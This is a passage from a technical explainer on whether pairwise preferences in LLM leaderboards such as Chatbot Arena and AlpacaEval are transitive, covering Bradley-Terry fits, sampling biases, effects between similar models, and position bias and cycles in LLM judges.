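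Noise also explains many failures of strong stochastic transitivity. If two models are nearly equal in strength, a stronger third model's true win rates against them are almost the same, so random errors put those two rates in the wrong order about half the time. All five samples break the strong condition somewhere, which would be unsurprising even if Bradley-Terry were exactly right.

GPT-4 beat every other selected model, which makes it the Condorcet winner. This is not evidence against single scores, because Bradley-Terry always implies a Condorcet winner unless two models tie for the top. GPT-4's wins suggest that any cycles in that sample are among weaker models, and a reader who only wants to know the best model can ignore those cycles.

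Even without a cycle, average results can disagree with a head-to-head record. In the sample of five newer text models, DeepSeek R1 beats DeepSeek V3 but does not have a higher average win rate. If every pair of models plays equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by average win rate, so it would not put R1 ahead. This disagreement could also be noise, but if real, it would affect the leaderboard's order.

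### Uneven sampling and removed models

Arena includes some companies' models in far more battles than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. In those battles, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to Arena, and they say its experience with the leaderboard prompted the study.

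If Bradley-Terry were exactly right, uneven sampling would make some scores less precise but would not bias them, so it is not evidence of cycles. It can, however, turn small matchup effects into differences in score. Suppose a model has independent matchup effects of 15 Elo points, the estimate from Xing's data, and its votes are split equally among ten opponents. The choice of opponents then typically shifts its score by about five points. That is close to the margin of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro in LMArena's example, and the published interval doesn't account for this shift. If most of the votes come from two or three opponents, the shift can be larger.

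Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared from active comparison without an announcement. The official list of removed models included only 47. Open-weight and open-source models made up 64% of the silent removals. They argue that removals can violate Bradley-Terry's assumptions and make rankings unreliable.

Once a model is removed, it can't meet models that arrive later, so its score relative to theirs has to be inferred through chains of shared opponents. Each step in the chain relies on additivity. Removing a model doesn't itself change any win rate or create a cycle, but it leaves fewer loops in which researchers could check whether additivity holds. Giving extra weight to models with few battles doesn't supply the missing matchups.

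The paper's best-known finding is that private testing can distort scores, which can happen even without cycles. Some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best one, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions were each scored with a standard error of eight points, the highest score would be about 16 points too high on average. This bias comes from choosing the luckiest result, so rating each model with several numbers instead of one would not remove it.

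### How a few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues tested how many votes they would have to remove to change the ranking. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes and refitted the scores. The refit confirms every change they report, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

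In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, the same number as in Xing's data, removing two votes was enough to swap first and second place. GPT-4-1106-preview moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. The two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. In a separate test, removing three votes was enough to swap fifth and sixth place. Swapping first and second place took more removals in the other datasets:

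| Dataset | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

If removing two votes swaps the top two models, they were practically level to begin with, and the swap does not point to hidden cycles. A vote moves a model's score in proportion to how unexpected the result was, so the votes that most affect a top model's score are its losses to weak opponents. Such losses also occur under Bradley-Terry, which allows no cycles. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing two of them would typically raise its score by about a third of an Elo point, while the score's standard error would be five or six points.

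Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert voters and 80 carefully designed questions. Their analysis shows that the gap between the top models also affects robustness, and MT-bench has only six models. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether MT-bench is more robust because of better votes or a wider gap.

When two models are this close, a small matchup effect can determine their order. A five-point shift from the choice of opponents is about fifteen times as large as the effect of removing the two votes. A confidence interval that allows for sampling noise will show that the leaders are close, but collecting more votes on the same schedule of matchups will not remove the shift.

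### Which models the tests cover

Xing's test covers models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. The older text sample that Gharat and colleagues examined includes weaker models, such as Alpaca-13B and Dolly-v2-12B, while their other Arena samples extend to models from the same generation as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. These results therefore don't establish how large matchup effects are among 2026 models.

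Matchup effects could matter more near the top of a newer leaderboard, where the scores are closer together. In LMArena's example from July 2025, two models in the top ten typically differ by about 26 Elo points, compared with about 120 for the pairs in Xing's data. Leaving noise aside, if matchup effects were still about 15 points, the cyclic share would be around 25% among those ten models, compared with less than 2% in the older data. Effects of that size could also reverse some of the closest matchups and create majority cycles. Testing for them would require several thousand votes for each pair of leading models.

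## Why Arena votes depart from one score per model

Xing's test shows that one score per model does not quite fit the votes, but it does not explain why. One possible cause is that voters separate similar models more sharply than unrelated ones. Another is that the votes combine different prompts and voters, and the models' ranking varies among them. Xing's explanation is that voters notice some differences between answers more easily than others.

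### Similar models

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu gave the example of choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener can ignore everything the recordings share, so a small advantage decides most choices. Choosing between either recording and a different kind of music depends more on taste, and an equally small advantage decides fewer of the choices.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a preprint, looked for this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes of one generation, two other models from one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

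L_ij = k_ij (s_i − s_j),

where the multiplier k measures decisiveness. It is 1 for unrelated pairs and takes one shared value for each kind of related pair. With a multiplier of 1.37, a forecast of 70% becomes 76%.

| Votes and method | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 votes, ties dropped | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) |
| 2025 votes, ties dropped | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |
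| 2023–24 votes, ties modelled separately | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2023–24 votes, ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2023–24 votes, new scores every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |

For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. These percentages correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 Elo points.

The 95% intervals for the older votes come from resampling whole model families, which matters because there are only 17 pairs of versions, from 12 families. The 2025 data covers newer models and has about a thirteenth as many votes. Each multiplier is uncertain on its own in the 2025 data, but the three together differ from Bradley-Terry when the vote threshold is slightly lower (p = 0.004).

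Counting ties as half wins, as the leaderboard does, hides part of the effect, because voters call a tie in 44% of votes between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Timing seems to matter less than how ties are counted. Arena shows new models often after launch, frequently against their predecessors, but giving every model a new score each week hardly changes the multipliers. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other have a multiplier of 0.99.

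### Shared noise

Thurstone's 1927 model could explain this. It assumes that a voter's impression of each answer is the AI model's score plus random noise. If two AI models tend to impress or disappoint together, much of the noise cancels when the voter compares them, so the better one wins more often than it would if the noise were independent. If the noise in unrelated models is uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a noise correlation of 0.47 between versions.

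Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, had already fitted a model of this kind to Arena votes. It divides each score gap by the spread of the noise in that pair's comparison:

L_ij = (s_i − s_j) / √v_ij, with v_ij = σ_ii + σ_jj − 2σ_ij.

Here σ_ii is the variance of model i's noise and σ_ij is its covariance with model j's. A large covariance makes v_ij small and the odds more lopsided. To avoid estimating a covariance for every pair, Ameli and colleagues build the covariances from a few numbers per model. They report that including covariance changed the rankings more than how ties were treated, although the top models stayed in much the same order. Most of the improvement in fit came from modelling ties better.

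Their model learns from the votes alone which pairs have correlated noise. Bakshi and colleagues instead fix the groups in advance and estimate three multipliers, so their result is easier to interpret and to check on new models.

### No cycles from a positive multiplier

Multiplying a score gap by a positive number never changes its sign, so the model with the higher score is always the favourite and majority cycles are impossible. The same is true of the covariance model. But the gaps no longer add up. Suppose a new version is 50 Elo points above the old one, and an unrelated model is 10 points below the old one. If the gap between the two versions is multiplied by 1.37, the new version beats the old one 59.7% of the time but beats the weaker unrelated model only 58.6% of the time. The log-odds around the triangle sum to 18.5 Elo points instead of zero.

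This example also violates strong stochastic transitivity. Moderate stochastic transitivity still holds as long as all the multipliers are between 1 and 2. If A is above B and B is above C, the smaller of those two gaps is at most half the A-to-C gap, so doubling it cannot make it larger than the A-to-C gap.

### Small gains in prediction

The correction for related models predicts held-out votes better than plain Bradley-Terry, mostly because it predicts ties better. With six extra parameters, it reduces log loss by 0.00096 per vote when ties count as a third outcome, and the tie parameters alone reduce it by 0.00091. Among decisive votes between related models, plain Bradley-Terry underestimates the log-odds by about 9%, and the multipliers roughly halve this error.

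Bakshi and colleagues compared this correction with more flexible models that don't use the family labels, including the covariance model and a general preference model equivalent to blade-chest, which gives each AI model four numbers. None reduced log loss by more than 0.0002 per vote overall, and they did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs absent from their training data. Blade-chest can represent majority cycles, so this result suggests that any cycles in the pooled votes are small or do not follow a simple pattern that carries over to new pairs. Tang and colleagues also found no gain from vector ratings on Arena.

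The family correction also barely changes the leaderboard on the 2023–24 votes. It moves the average model by 2.2 Elo points and no model by more than 8, and no two related models swap places. About 89% of those votes compare unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores. On the 2025 votes, a version of the correction based on the similarity of the answers moves some models by up to 21 points.

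To test whether the multipliers carry over to new models, Bakshi and colleagues estimated them on the older votes and applied them unchanged to the 2025 votes. They fitted the new models' scores only to votes between unrelated models, then predicted the votes between related ones. Log loss on decisive votes fell by 0.00014 per vote, but the 95% interval runs from an increase of 0.00292 to a decrease of 0.00168, so the test is inconclusive. The older multipliers also seem too large for the new models. The single multiplier that best fits the new related pairs is about 1.11, and resampling whole labs gives an interval that includes 1.

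The distortion matters most to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, about 260 decisive votes between the two versions are enough to estimate that win rate with a typical error of three percentage points. If the votes instead compare the versions with other models, and the lab calculates the win rate from ordinary scores, a bias of about 2.5 percentage points remains however many votes it collects.

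### Similar wording

If similar answers cause the effect, measured similarity should predict it without family labels. Bakshi and colleagues measured how similar the wording of the two answers in each vote was, then averaged the results for each pair of models. In the 2025 votes, an increase of one standard deviation in wording similarity goes with a multiplier of 1.12. Wording similarity alone improves the fit far more than the labels do, and adding the labels to it improves the fit almost no further.

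The result is less clear in a smaller set of votes from 2024, where similarity in formatting predicts decisiveness better than similarity in wording, and the family labels still add information. In both sets, how similarly the answers are written predicts decisiveness better than how similar they are in meaning. But related models tend to write alike, and some prompts, such as requests for code, may make any two models' answers more alike, so these results cannot establish that similar wording itself makes voters more decisive.

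Family relationships also explain only a small part of the misfit. Pairwise results vary around the fitted win rates 1.71 times as much as independent votes would in the 2023–24 data, and 1.13 times as much in the 2025 data. The three multipliers remove only about a tenth of the excess in each set. By the one-eighth rule, the whole excess corresponds to a typical matchup effect of 13 or 14 Elo points in both sets, close to the 15 points from Xing's data, though the 2025 estimate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 17. Some of the excess may come from models changing over time or from people who vote repeatedly, so these figures are probably upper estimates of lasting matchup effects.

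### How mixed prompts create a cycle

A leaderboard pools votes on different types of prompt. Even if, within each type, one score per model fits the votes exactly, the pooled votes can form a majority cycle. Suppose three types of prompt are equally common, and models A, B and C rank differently on each. Within each type, a model beats the next one down 80% of the time, so by additivity the first beats the last 94% of the time.

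| Order on this type of prompt | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80% | 80% | 6% |
| B, C, A | 6% | 80% | 80% |
| C, A, B | 80% | 6% | 80% |
| All prompts | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Bradley-Terry, fitted to the pooled votes, gives all three models equal scores and predicts a 50% win rate in every matchup. The same happens if the three orders come from three groups of voters instead of three types of prompt.

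The cycle comes from averaging probabilities instead of log-odds. A's log-odds against B are 1.39 on two types of prompt and −2.77 on the third, so they average exactly zero. But doubling the log-odds from 1.39 to 2.77 raises the win probability only from 80% to 94%, so A gains more votes from its two moderate advantages than it loses from its one large disadvantage.

Learning the 55% win rates with a cyclic rating model would reduce log loss by only 0.006 per vote compared with a coin toss. Fitting separate Bradley-Terry scores for each type of prompt would reduce it by 0.285, about fifty times as much. Researchers could therefore find no useful cycles in pooled votes even if win rates differed greatly between types of prompt.

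The models also have to differ a lot between prompts to produce a visible cycle. If each model beats the next one down 60% of the time instead of 80%, the pooled win rates are only 50.3%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even match, you need about 300,000 votes per pair, compared with about 700 in the original example.

### Two populations with the same win rates

Pooling votes can also hide disagreements that produce no cycle. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes two populations of users choosing among six models, A to F. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. In the second, there are ten equally common orders. In both populations, each model beats every model after it in the alphabet 60% of the time.

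The win-rate tables are identical, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from A to F in both populations. In the first population, 40% of users like the top three models least, while in the second, every user's favourite is among the top three. No rating system that uses only pairwise win rates can detect this difference, however many numbers it gives each model, so blade-chest and disc ratings would also fail.

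Haghtalab and colleagues test for this failure with a condition called local stability. A leaderboard's top k models satisfy it if, for every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k of them. In the first population, the top three fail because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to each of A, B and C.

They then tested Bradley-Terry on a simulation based on 2025 Arena votes. They fitted a separate ranking of the top 20 models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user belonged to one category and ranked the models in an order that varied randomly around that category's ranking. With little random variation, Bradley-Terry's top four and top five both failed the condition. With moderate variation, only the top five failed, and with a lot of variation, nothing did. Real people ask about many things, so treating each category as a separate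 group of users may exaggerate how much users disagree. The simulation shows that differences between categories could leave a sizeable group badly served, but it doesn't show that such a group exists.

### Evidence from languages and tasks

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that such disagreements are widespread on Arena, especially between languages. They analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from the same 2025 data, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Bradley-Terry rankings for different languages and language families differed sharply from the overall ranking, while those for tasks such as coding or creative writing differed much less. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages.

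Some models are plausibly better in some languages than in others, but small samples could produce much of this pattern. Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, which gives each of the 52 models about two matches on average. A model that wins or loses both gets an extreme score, so scores in small language groups would spread widely even if language made no difference. Moondra and colleagues also found that the language rankings fit the votes much better than the overall ranking did, but they measured this on the same votes they used to fit the rankings. A fair test would measure how well the rankings predict held-out votes in each language.

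Two other findings by Moondra and colleagues are also weaker evidence than they seem. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out because another voter chose the opposite model in the same matchup. But 72% would also cancel if every voter had the same 64% chance of preferring the stronger model, since the 36% of votes for the weaker model would cancel an equal number for the stronger one. They also found five rankings that together account for over 96% of votes, at a margin where the overall ranking accounts for only 21%. But a vote counts if any one of the five predicts it confidently enough, so any ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse would together account for every vote.

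Language differences also don't explain the effect of similar models. When Bakshi and colleagues used only English prompts, the multipliers were still 1.33 for versions, 1.17 for sizes and 1.11 within a lab.

### Limited attention

Xing's explanation starts from what voters notice. A subtle factual error may matter a great deal but be hard to spot, while an answer that ignores the question is obviously bad. In the model, the log-odds of a choice are

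L_ij = η_ij + β_ij (s_i − s_j),

where the scores are the values a voter would assign after careful thought. β_ij is the attention that the difference receives, and η_ij is a default tendency, such as a preference for a familiar format. If the defaults are zero, the formula is the same as that of Bakshi and colleagues, and it cannot produce a majority cycle either.

According to Bakshi and colleagues, limited attention should make votes less decisive when two models are hard to tell apart. Near-copies seem to be such pairs, yet votes between them are more decisive. This is evidence against limited attention as the cause, as long as similar answers are harder to compare. They may be easier to compare in some ways, since a reader can line them up and look only at what differs. Bakshi and colleagues also found that votes are less decisive when the answers differ a lot in length, which would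 fit an attention account in which similar answers are easier to compare.

If inattentive voters tend to call near-copies a tie, dropping ties leaves mostly votes from people who noticed a difference, which makes the result for the pair look more decisive. This could explain part of the version effect, which is smaller when the analysis includes ties.

Differences in attention between voters are not enough to create a cycle. If every pair of models gets the same mix of careful and careless voters, and defaults average out, the pooled win rate still rises with the gap in true value. A single score per model is then enough, though the curve may no longer be the Bradley-Terry one. Attention has to vary between pairs to break the pattern in other ways.

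Only the product of attention and the gap in value can be estimated from votes. A 55% win rate has log-odds of 0.2, which could mean a gap of 0.2 with full attention or a gap of 1 with a fifth of the attention. Xing proves that, without defaults, any scores that rank the favourite higher in every matchup can fit the win rates exactly, given suitable attention multipliers. If the defaults can also vary freely between pairs, any scores can fit them.

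Recorded voting times might help distinguish a small difference between two answers from a large one that voters missed. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The right answer was known, so Xing did not have to infer attention and value together. The true difference affected some people's choices about six times as strongly as others'. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Reading two chatbot answers is a very different task, though.

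### What Arena votes cannot separate

Mixing prompts can also make results between similar models look more decisive, even if similarity has no effect on individual votes. Suppose a new version leads the old one by 0.5 in log-odds on every prompt and so wins 62% of the time. The new version leads an unrelated model by 1.5 on half the prompts and trails it by 0.5 on the other half. Its average lead is also 0.5, but its pooled win rate is only 60%, or 0.395 in log-odds. The pooled log-odds are therefore 1.27 times as large for the related pair, about the same as the multiplier for sizes, even though Bradley-Terry is exactly right on each prompt.

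Related models tend to be strong on the same topics. Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score per topic. If differences between topics caused the effect, the separate scores should have reduced the multipliers, but the multipliers rose slightly. But prompts within a topic still vary a lot, and each Arena prompt typically gets only one judgment, so the votes cannot rule out that these finer differences cause the effect.

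One experiment used four language models as judges, which could compare the same answers repeatedly. Each judge chose the best of three answers. In some cases two of the answers came from related models, and in others an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related pair. If one score per model were enough, this replacement would not change the odds between the other two models. When Bakshi and colleagues pooled all the prompts, including the second related model instead of its replacement raised the unrelated model's log-odds against the first related model by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), since the second took choices mainly from the first. Within individual prompts the average shift was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), although it was clearly positive for two of the four judges. Much of the pooled effect may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts.

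Human ratings are ambiguous in the same way. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated several answers on one screen, ratings of two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.50 after allowing for each model's average, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Either shared noise or shared strengths on particular prompts would produce this pattern. To separate the two, researchers would need many people to judge the same answers to the same prompts, with related and unrelated models paired at random. Repeated votes by the same people across prompts would then show whether the remaining disagreement comes from stable differences in taste or from what each voter happened to notice.

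## Cycles when a language model is the judge

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many leaderboards use a language model to choose between answers. To save more time and money, they often compare every entrant with one fixed model, the baseline, and rank the entrants by their win rates against it. AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, uses GPT-4-Turbo as both baseline and judge. Arena-Hard-Auto also uses a fixed baseline. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Arena-Hard-Auto's judge writes its own answer to the prompt, rates the two models' answers on a five-point preference scale, and then rates them again in reverse order.

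### Why a fixed baseline needs transitivity

If the judge's preferences are cyclic, the ranking depends on the baseline. In the 70% rock-paper-scissors game, each baseline gives a different order:

| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper (70%) | Rock (50%) | Scissors (30%) |
| Paper | Scissors (70%) | Paper (50%) | Rock (30%) |
| Scissors | Rock (70%) | Scissors (50%) | Paper (30%) |

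Leaving ties aside, every baseline gives the same ranking exactly when strong stochastic transitivity holds, meaning that a model that usually beats another does at least as well as that model against any third. This condition is weaker than additivity but stronger than the absence of cycles. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. There is no cycle, but using C as the baseline ranks B above A, even though A usually beats B.

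Data from a fixed-baseline leaderboard can't reveal this problem. Each model is compared only with the baseline, so the matchups form a star with no loops, and one score per model reproduces every observed win rate exactly. To find a violation, someone has to compare the entrants with each other.

### Hard and soft non-transitivity

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. AlpacaEval labels the two answers "m" and "M" and tells the judge to reply with the label of the better one. The judge's probabilities for the two labels give a preference between 0 and 1. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Xu and colleagues averaged four calls for each pair of answers, two in each order.

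Their hard measure is the percentage of prompts on which the three preferences among a trio of models are inconsistent. A preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. Each of the three pairs has three possible outcomes, which makes 27 combinations. Of these, 14 are inconsistent, but only two are cycles. The other 12 involve ties. For example, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Those verdicts can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

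The soft measure compares each preference with the one that additivity implies from the other two pairs:

implied log-odds of A over B = log-odds of A over C − log-odds of B over C.

It then averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions that is zero when they match, over the three pairs. This distinguishes slight inconsistencies from outright contradictions. As printed, however, the formula computes the divergence for individual calls before averaging, so position bias alone can raise the result. Suppose a judge always gives 90% to the first answer, and each pair is shown in alphabetical order. The log-odds are then 2.2 for A over B, A over C and B over C, but additivity implies that the log-odds for A over B should be zero.

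### How often judges contradict themselves on one prompt

A cycle on a single prompt comes from the judge, because the three answers stay the same. Xu and colleagues picked four trios of models by how close their AlpacaEval win rates were. The first figure in each cell is the hard measure, and the second is the rate without the tie band, which leaves almost only cycles:

| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
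|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% / 0.2% | 21.4% / 1.1% |
| Top model far ahead, other two close | 6.0% / 1.2% | 22.5% / 0.2% |
| Top two close, third far behind | 4.0% / 1.0% | 22.9% / 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% / 2.9% | 20.9% / 2.0% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, violations are most common when all three models are close. Across all 1,140 trios of the 20 models, both measures also peak where the win rates are nearly equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo shows no such pattern. It appears far less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo on the hard measure, almost entirely because of ties.

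If verdicts were coin flips, 25% of trios would be cyclic, so both judges are well below chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that once both orders are averaged, other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, decide GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences. Ranking answers by length would never produce a cycle, so this judge's low rate isn't a sign of good judgement.

### Position bias and close answers

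In the close trio, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same model in both orders for all three pairs on only 217 of the 805 prompts. One of those 217 prompts had a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, order changed at least one verdict on over 96% of prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity. They also conclude that it isn't the only cause, because some violations remain when order makes no difference, but in this trio only one prompt supports that claim.

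Judging each pair of answers in both orders, instead of one order picked at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction in the trio of closely matched models. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations, because opposite verdicts in the two orders average to about 50% and create more ties.

Changing the judge's instructions helped little. In the close trio, a checklist of yes-or-no criteria lowered violations from 68 to 64 and left the number of cycles at 23. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing made its verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers but raised the number of cycles to 47. One possible reason is that, after writing out its reasoning, a judge usually gives almost all the probability to one label. If its verdict flips when the answers are swapped, the two results average to almost exactly 50%, and tiny differences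 decide the favourite. Without the tie band, allowing the judge to declare ties led to even more violations.

### Newer judges

Most violations by other judges also involve ties. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the order of the answers changed, and looked for violations in sets of four or five answers. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of sets contained a violation. Using the judge's probabilities to break ties lowered this to 4.4%. They report that accuracy held steady or improved, but their measure counts a tie as an error whenever one answer is better, so even breaking ties at random would raise accuracy.

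In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of trios of summaries were cyclic, depending on the judge. Gupta and Kumar stress that a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle, but eight summaries make 56 trios, so even a low rate of cycles can affect many documents. At a rate of 0.8%, randomly scattered cycles would affect about 36% of documents, and the judge with that rate had cycles in 33%. Mistral-Small's cycles were more concentrated, with 17 of the 56 trios cyclic on its worst document, more than the 14 expected if it had chosen at random.

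*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher rates of cycles for long answers to questions, with 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It appears to leave out some trios in which one answer beats both others, which raises the rates because those trios can't be cyclic.

The newest judges in these studies, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, produced no cycles. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested them and four small open models on school texts and student essays, again counting verdicts that changed with the order of the texts as ties. Between 4% and 29% of trios violated transitivity, nearly all with two ties and a clear win. The published percentages match counts out of about 240 trios in each collection, so a true cycle rate of 1% would be easy to miss. Counting order-dependent verdicts as ties also removes the close calls that would otherwise produce many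 of the cycles. The judges also compared texts written by people, which may differ more in quality than leading models' answers do.

Brocai and Becker also find that consistency is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with teachers' ratings (0.68 and 0.69). Most inconsistencies occur in close pairs, which have little effect on the overall ranking but matter more on a leaderboard whose top models are nearly equal.

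### From single prompts to win rates

A leaderboard averages win rates over many prompts, so contradictions on single prompts may cancel out. Xu and colleagues found no majority cycles among the 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders. Even if all 23 cycles in the close trio ran in the same direction, they would shift each win rate by only about 1.4 percentage points compared with an even split on those prompts.

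One majority cycle appeared with a single call per pair in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. In the full results, the three models are within 12 Elo points of each other, so noise could easily have produced the cycle.

The win rates still weren't additive. GPT-4-Turbo's answers scored 50% against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Under additivity, GPT-4-Turbo's would also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus's, but they scored 72%. This one trio is weak evidence, since the log-odds around it sum to 0.19 rather than zero, and the standard error would be about 0.13 if every verdict were an independent win or loss. Inconsistent judging is also not the only possible cause. As with Arena votes, averaging over different prompts can break additivity or create a cycle even if the judge is perfectly consistent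 on each prompt.

Different judges can also agree closely on the overall ranking. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2, write jokes for two sets of prompts, with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as judges. On each set, the two judges' rankings differed on the order of only 2 of the 36 pairs of models. This agreement doesn't rule out majority cycles, because a Bradley-Terry fit produces a ranking even when the win rates contain a cycle.

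### How much the baseline changes the ranking

Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only four models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Counting matching positions exaggerates the instability, because when one model moves from tenth to fifth, the five models it passes each drop a place, and six positions change.

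In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 newer models, 750 prompts and five newer judges. They checked each baseline's ranking against the ranking from a round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the two rankings differed on the order of 5 of the 231 pairs of models for the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, and 21 for the worst, o3.

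They attribute most of this difference to wasted comparisons. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those results don't show how the others compare. Weak baselines have the opposite problem of losing too often, and models in the middle work best. Comparisons would be wasted in this way even if the judge's preferences were transitive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that, with o3 as the baseline, detecting a small advantage of one model over another takes about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

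Baseline dependence alone doesn't measure cycles, because with a limited number of prompts, some of it comes from noise, and the amount of noise depends on the baseline.

### Replacing the baseline with a round-robin

Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. They enter the judge's preferences as fractional wins, so a preference of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a win for one model and 0.3 for the other. They compared the results with a Chatbot Arena ranking from September 2024 that corrects for style:

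| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in a different order from Arena (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval with length control | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin with length control | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The last column is calculated from the Kendall correlation. The round-robin corrects four or five pairs, while length control, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, corrects 17 or 18. Length control may do better partly because the reference, the Arena ranking, also corrects for length.

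A judge biased toward a model's style will favour that model against most opponents, so adding opponents doesn't correct the bias. For example, yi-large-preview ranks first on both AlpacaEval and the round-robin, but sixth on Arena. Length control moves it to third on AlpacaEval and fourth in the round-robin, one Elo point behind third place. The smaller Yi-34B-Chat moves further with length control, from seventh on AlpacaEval and eighth in the round-robin to fourteenth on both. It ranks seventeenth on Arena.

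The gain from the round-robin may have little to do with cycles, because the round-robin also uses ten times as many comparisons. In the newer study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a smaller gain. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation with Arena was 0.495 for the round-robin and 0.480 for the average single baseline. Some baselines did better than the round-robin, but using o3 gave a correlation of only 0.32, so a round-robin mainly protects against choosing a bad baseline.

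The Bradley-Terry fit averages over cycles but leaves them in the win-rate table. The ranking no longer depends on one chosen opponent, but it does depend on which models are in the pool, as in the example with extra copies of scissors. Gupta and Kumar found no overall improvement from methods that reverse verdicts to remove the cycles. Compared with Bradley-Terry, these methods agreed with human rankings of coherence on one more pair of systems for one judge, one fewer for another, and the same number for the other two.

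### The cost of a cheaper tournament

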